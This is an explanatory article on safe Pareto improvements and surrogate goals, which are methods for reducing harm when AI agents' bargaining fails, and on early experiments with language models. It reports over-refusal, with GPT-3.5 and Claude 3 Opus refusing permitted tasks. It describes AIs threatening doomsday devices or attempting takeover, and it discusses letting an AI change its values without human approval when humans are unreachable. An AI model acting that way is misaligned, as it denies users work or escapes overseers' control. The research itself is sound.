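If Ann and Ben can't rule out incompatible demands, they can still try to reduce the harm from a clash. Since 2016 a small group of researchers has looked for ways to do this without predicting the split or settling what is fair. Both parties would bargain as they would have anyway, but lose less when bargaining fails.

### Deflecting threats

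Suppose an AI agent bargains over the $10 on Ben's behalf, and Ann can threaten the attack that costs her $1 and Ben $5. Before the talks, Ben gives his agent an extra goal: to stop Ann from burning a dollar. The agent cares about this exactly as much as about stopping the attack.

Ann can now threaten to burn a dollar instead. The agent gives in as often as it would have to the threat of attack, so Ann gains as much as before. But when it refuses and she carries out her threat, Ben loses nothing. If the agent refuses 30 percent of the time and Ann always follows through, threats of attack would have cost Ben an average of $1.50 each.

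The extra goal is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares surrogate goals with other defenses. If Ben committed to ignoring all threats, Ann would be worse off, but a surrogate goal doesn't hurt her. Ben could also pay Ann to leave him alone, but he would first have to work out how strong her position is, which a surrogate goal doesn't require.

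Ann must be confident that the agent cares about the burned dollar. She also needs a reason to switch from threatening an attack to threatening to burn money, since both threats cost her $1 to carry out and work equally well. Ben could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the attack threat, but if Ann has never heard of surrogate goals, this changes how the agent responds to a real danger. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni suggested making the substitute threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn 90 cents as it would to the threat of the $1 attack, which saves Ann 10 cents whenever she follows through.

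### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the concept for players who send representatives to act for them. By default, the players tell their representatives to do the best they can in the original game, Γ. They could also jointly restrict what the representatives may do and tell them to value the outcomes differently, which creates a new game, Γˢ. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach in Γ. The new game is an SPI if

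u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

with certainty for every player, where u is the players' own payoffs and not the ones they gave their representatives.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or yield, and can send either its army or only its leader. A country that sends only its leader against an army gets −5 and the other gets 5, so sending the army is always better. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war if both sent armies but do no harm if both sent only their unarmed leaders.

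Under the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), both countries forbid armies and tell their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
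| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is safe under two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and in the zero and unit of each player's payoff scale. The representatives would therefore demand the desert without armies exactly when they would have demanded it with armies. Each country gains 4 if there would have been a war, and nothing changes otherwise.

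Neither country has to estimate the chance of war. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they fight one time in 16 and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. The SPI raises this to 1. If the representatives were certain to fight, the SPI would raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1.

The instructions have to be conditional, since a country that disarmed alone would face an army. But in some games, one player can create an SPI alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to choose between projects as if it were still stealing under tight control. The second robot then has no reason to control access, and both owners do better.

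An SPI is better than the default, but a player might prefer a third set of instructions to both. For example, one of the countries might expect to do better by ordering its representative to demand the desert no matter what. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Later work on renegotiation tries to close the gap by starting from whatever strategy a party would otherwise have chosen.

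### Promises that others can check afterwards

The desert agreement works only if each country can verify what the other's representative is trying to achieve. That may be impossible when the representative is a person or a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) therefore studies promises that others can check just by watching what happens. Courts can enforce such promises, and a party that breaks one can lose its reputation.

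Their example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send navies, they get −10 each. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they share control and get 2 each. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but would lose by doing so alone. If both claim all of it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1.

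Suppose each country expects to get about 5. No fixed agreement can satisfy both, because the largest total available is 7. They can still agree to settle the dispute with a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The result determines a lottery over real actions, and both have promised to carry out whichever actions it selects.

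They choose the lotteries so that a payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2. A payoff of 5 stays the same, while 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, and −10 becomes −4. (The paper lists −5.5 for the last, which doesn't fit its formula. An even lottery between two navies and two announcements gives −4.) To get 5 and 2, for example, they both claim the whole seaway, and the country that wrote "navy" is the one to send its navy two times in three.

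Every payoff changes by the same formula, so the countries have the same reasons to write "navy" as they had to send one. Each result is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces. But each country still loses 4 in a clash, whereas a clash in the desert example became harmless. The representatives in that example feared a loss that their countries wouldn't suffer. In a token game, the countries play for themselves, so a clash has to stay bad enough to preserve their incentives.

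The paper also considers promises not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An efficient method does exist for token games with lotteries. If all the parties can prove what they would have done by default, they can promise to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. An SPI then exists whenever a wasteful outcome remains after the parties remove the options they would never choose.

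In November 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) added payments between players. In its version of Chicken, both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Ben can also concede outright, which gives Ann 8 and him 0. He would never do that for free, but he might if she paid him. If the token result has Ann driving on and Ben swerving, he concedes and she pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3. With similar arrangements for the other results, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each of them −2 instead of −9.

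Promises to destroy money can also make an SPI possible. If the only way to improve an outcome for Ann would also improve it for Ben and so change his incentives, he can promise to burn what he gains. The parties can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token result. With such contracts, SPIs exist in essentially every game except those where the players' payoffs always have the same total. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments, made SPIs more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

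### Renegotiating after a clash

All of these schemes except the one-sided ones require the parties to agree on a new game before they play. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether each party would choose an SPI for itself, given its own beliefs about the other. They used program games and didn't assume that the parties' beliefs are accurate or that their programs are in equilibrium.

Ann starts with the program she would otherwise have submitted and turns it into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

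1. It checks whether Ben's program can renegotiate too. If not, it does what her original program would have done.
2. If Ben's program can renegotiate, it works out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both. If they name the same one, they carry it out. Otherwise the original result stands.

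DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its values. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to take over without using the device. Slepnev proposed in 2017 that the parties could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war. Single combat between champions is a possible historical precedent.

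Ann can lose by using such a program only if Ben would treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. Otherwise, she gets what she would have got anyway if his program doesn't renegotiate with hers, and at least as much if it does. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume she is certain that, if the two programs don't reach a new deal, his will respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to her original. Under this assumption, a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation.

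But Ann and Ben may name different improvements. Suppose a fight gives each of them −10, and the efficient deals run from (2, 8) to (8, 2), with Ann's payoff first. If Ann will replace the fight only with (8, 2) and Ben only with (2, 8), they still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this as the SPI selection problem.

In the 2024 paper's solution, each program names a set of acceptable outcomes. Ann's set contains whatever she would have accepted anyway, plus all the outcomes that give Ben exactly 2 and her anything from 2 to 8. Ben likewise adds all the outcomes that give Ann exactly 2 and him anything from 2 to 8. The two additions have one outcome in common, (2, 2), so the programs can settle there without agreeing on a fair split. Each party is then assured of 2, the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient deal. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum.

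Ann can accept (2, 2) without giving Ben a reason to refuse her highest demand, because it gives him no more than he would get by giving in. If she offered (5, 5) as the fallback, he would do better by refusing her highest demand than by accepting it. She also makes her additions depend on Ben's program, so that (2, 2) can replace a fight but not a deal that would have given her more.

The guarantee can help a lot when fighting is worse than surrender, but it doesn't make the result efficient. Ann and Ben get a total of 4 when they could have had 10. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, with some beliefs, the parties get no more than this minimum. For example, if Ann thinks Ben will probably accept (8, 2), she has a reason not to add outcomes that are better for him.

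In the ordinary $10 problem, the guarantee is worth nothing, because a party that gives in completely gets $0, the same as it gets with no deal. In the lopsided problem, the guarantee would leave Ann with 6 and Ben with 0 after a clash. Armstrong's scheme would give Ben more, but nobody has shown that each party would choose it for itself.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* states that its result requires the parties to know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, commit independently of each other, and find each other's commitments perfectly credible. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need independent commitments, though he wants to check this more carefully.

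The version with sets also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. Ann's program offers the fallback to any program of the same type, however hard it bargains. Suppose that without the fallback, Ben would agree to replace a fight with (5, 5). Once he knows that he will get at least 2, he can insist on (2, 8) with much less to lose. The proof rules this out by assuming that Ben won't narrow his own set in response to Ann's additions, but he may have a reason to. DiGiovanni thinks Ann could solve the problem by offering the fallback only if Ben doesn't bargain harder because of it, but he hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

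### Will cheaper fights lead to higher demands?

An SPI improves the result of any given pair of demands, but the parties may choose different demands once they know that a clash will be less harmful. Suppose Ann is sure to get 5 if she asks for it, while a demand for 8 succeeds only if Ben gives way. If the alternative is a fight that gives her −10, asking for 8 is worthwhile only if she is more than 83 percent sure that he will give way. If an SPI replaces the fight with an outcome that gives her 2, she needs to be only 50 percent sure. If both raise their demands from 5 to 8 for this reason, they get 2 each instead of 5.

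The 2026 agenda considers two conditions that Ben might set before he takes part. One is participation independence, which requires Ann to demand the same as she would have if he had not taken part. Ben then can't worsen his position by joining, and he can refuse if she would raise her demand in response. In the 2024 paper's setting, where the parties choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs meet this condition automatically.

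Foreknowledge independence is stricter. Ann must demand what she would have demanded if she had known, before choosing, that Ben wouldn't take part. Suppose she is 70 percent sure he will give way to a demand for 8. If she knew that he wouldn't renegotiate, that demand would be worth

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10) = 2.6,

so she would ask for 5. If she knew that he would renegotiate, it would be worth 6.2. When she thinks he is 90 percent likely to renegotiate, it is worth 5.84 on average, so she asks for 8 whether or not he does. This satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. And if Ben turns out not to renegotiate and insists on 5, they have a fight that they would have avoided if she had not been counting on the fallback.

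DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is still unclear, though some researchers consider it important. The requirement's main advantage is that giving an AI an SPI wouldn't make the AI more dangerous to those who don't use one. The timing of adopting a surrogate goal may also matter. An AI that already has the goal will take threats against it seriously when choosing what to demand. If the AI sets its demands first, knowing that it will later deflect any threats, it has less reason to be careful.

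Both conditions concern what Ann would have done in other circumstances, which Ben may find hard to verify. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty. If Ann gives her AI a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, Ben might only have to check that she has changed its goals.

Another problem is that agents who refuse to take part might bargain harder against someone who uses SPIs. Ann can respond by denying the fallback to any agent that does this, which removes much of the benefit of bargaining harder. But this works only if other agents examine her program closely. An AI that avoids learning too much in case it is exploited might check only whether she uses SPIs, and demand more if she does.

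### Shutting out the option

Parties can also lose the chance to use an SPI by committing too early. An AI that has irrevocably bound itself to fight over any demand above half can't later agree to a simulated fight instead. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort by their developers, but he doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on, given how much damage a conflict between them could do.

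A sensible safety rule could stop an AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, but developers would have to specify what counts as a surrogate goal and when humans are out of reach.

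### Surrogate goals in language models

In the first experiments on surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumors. Each scenario also had a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

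The researchers compared four methods on models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to give its usual responses to ordinary threats when it faced surrogate ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
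- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in. They also used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether the methods made models try to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat. For instance, a model would have taken the goal too far if it spent its owner's resources on stopping an art installation that burned banknotes.

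| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability, while the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. The procedure didn't work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

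These results show that developers can give a model roughly the right responses without changing much else. But the models are several generations old, and in the experiments they could only give in or refuse. Some tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers wrote prompts that produced more varied behavior. They also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models often gave in to those as readily as to real ones. No one had to choose which threat to make, so the experiments did not test whether a real threatener would trust a surrogate goal enough to target it.

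The Center on Long-Term Risk has also begun testing whether models would rashly rule out SPIs. It looks for models that recommend irrevocable commitments without considering safer alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or fail to gather information before a high-stakes decision even though they have the time and tools. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

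The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the center has posted a brief report on the first of these tests, but a staff shortage is holding the work back. The center's public guide to the tests, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes the workflow and the kinds of mistake to look for but gives no failure rates.
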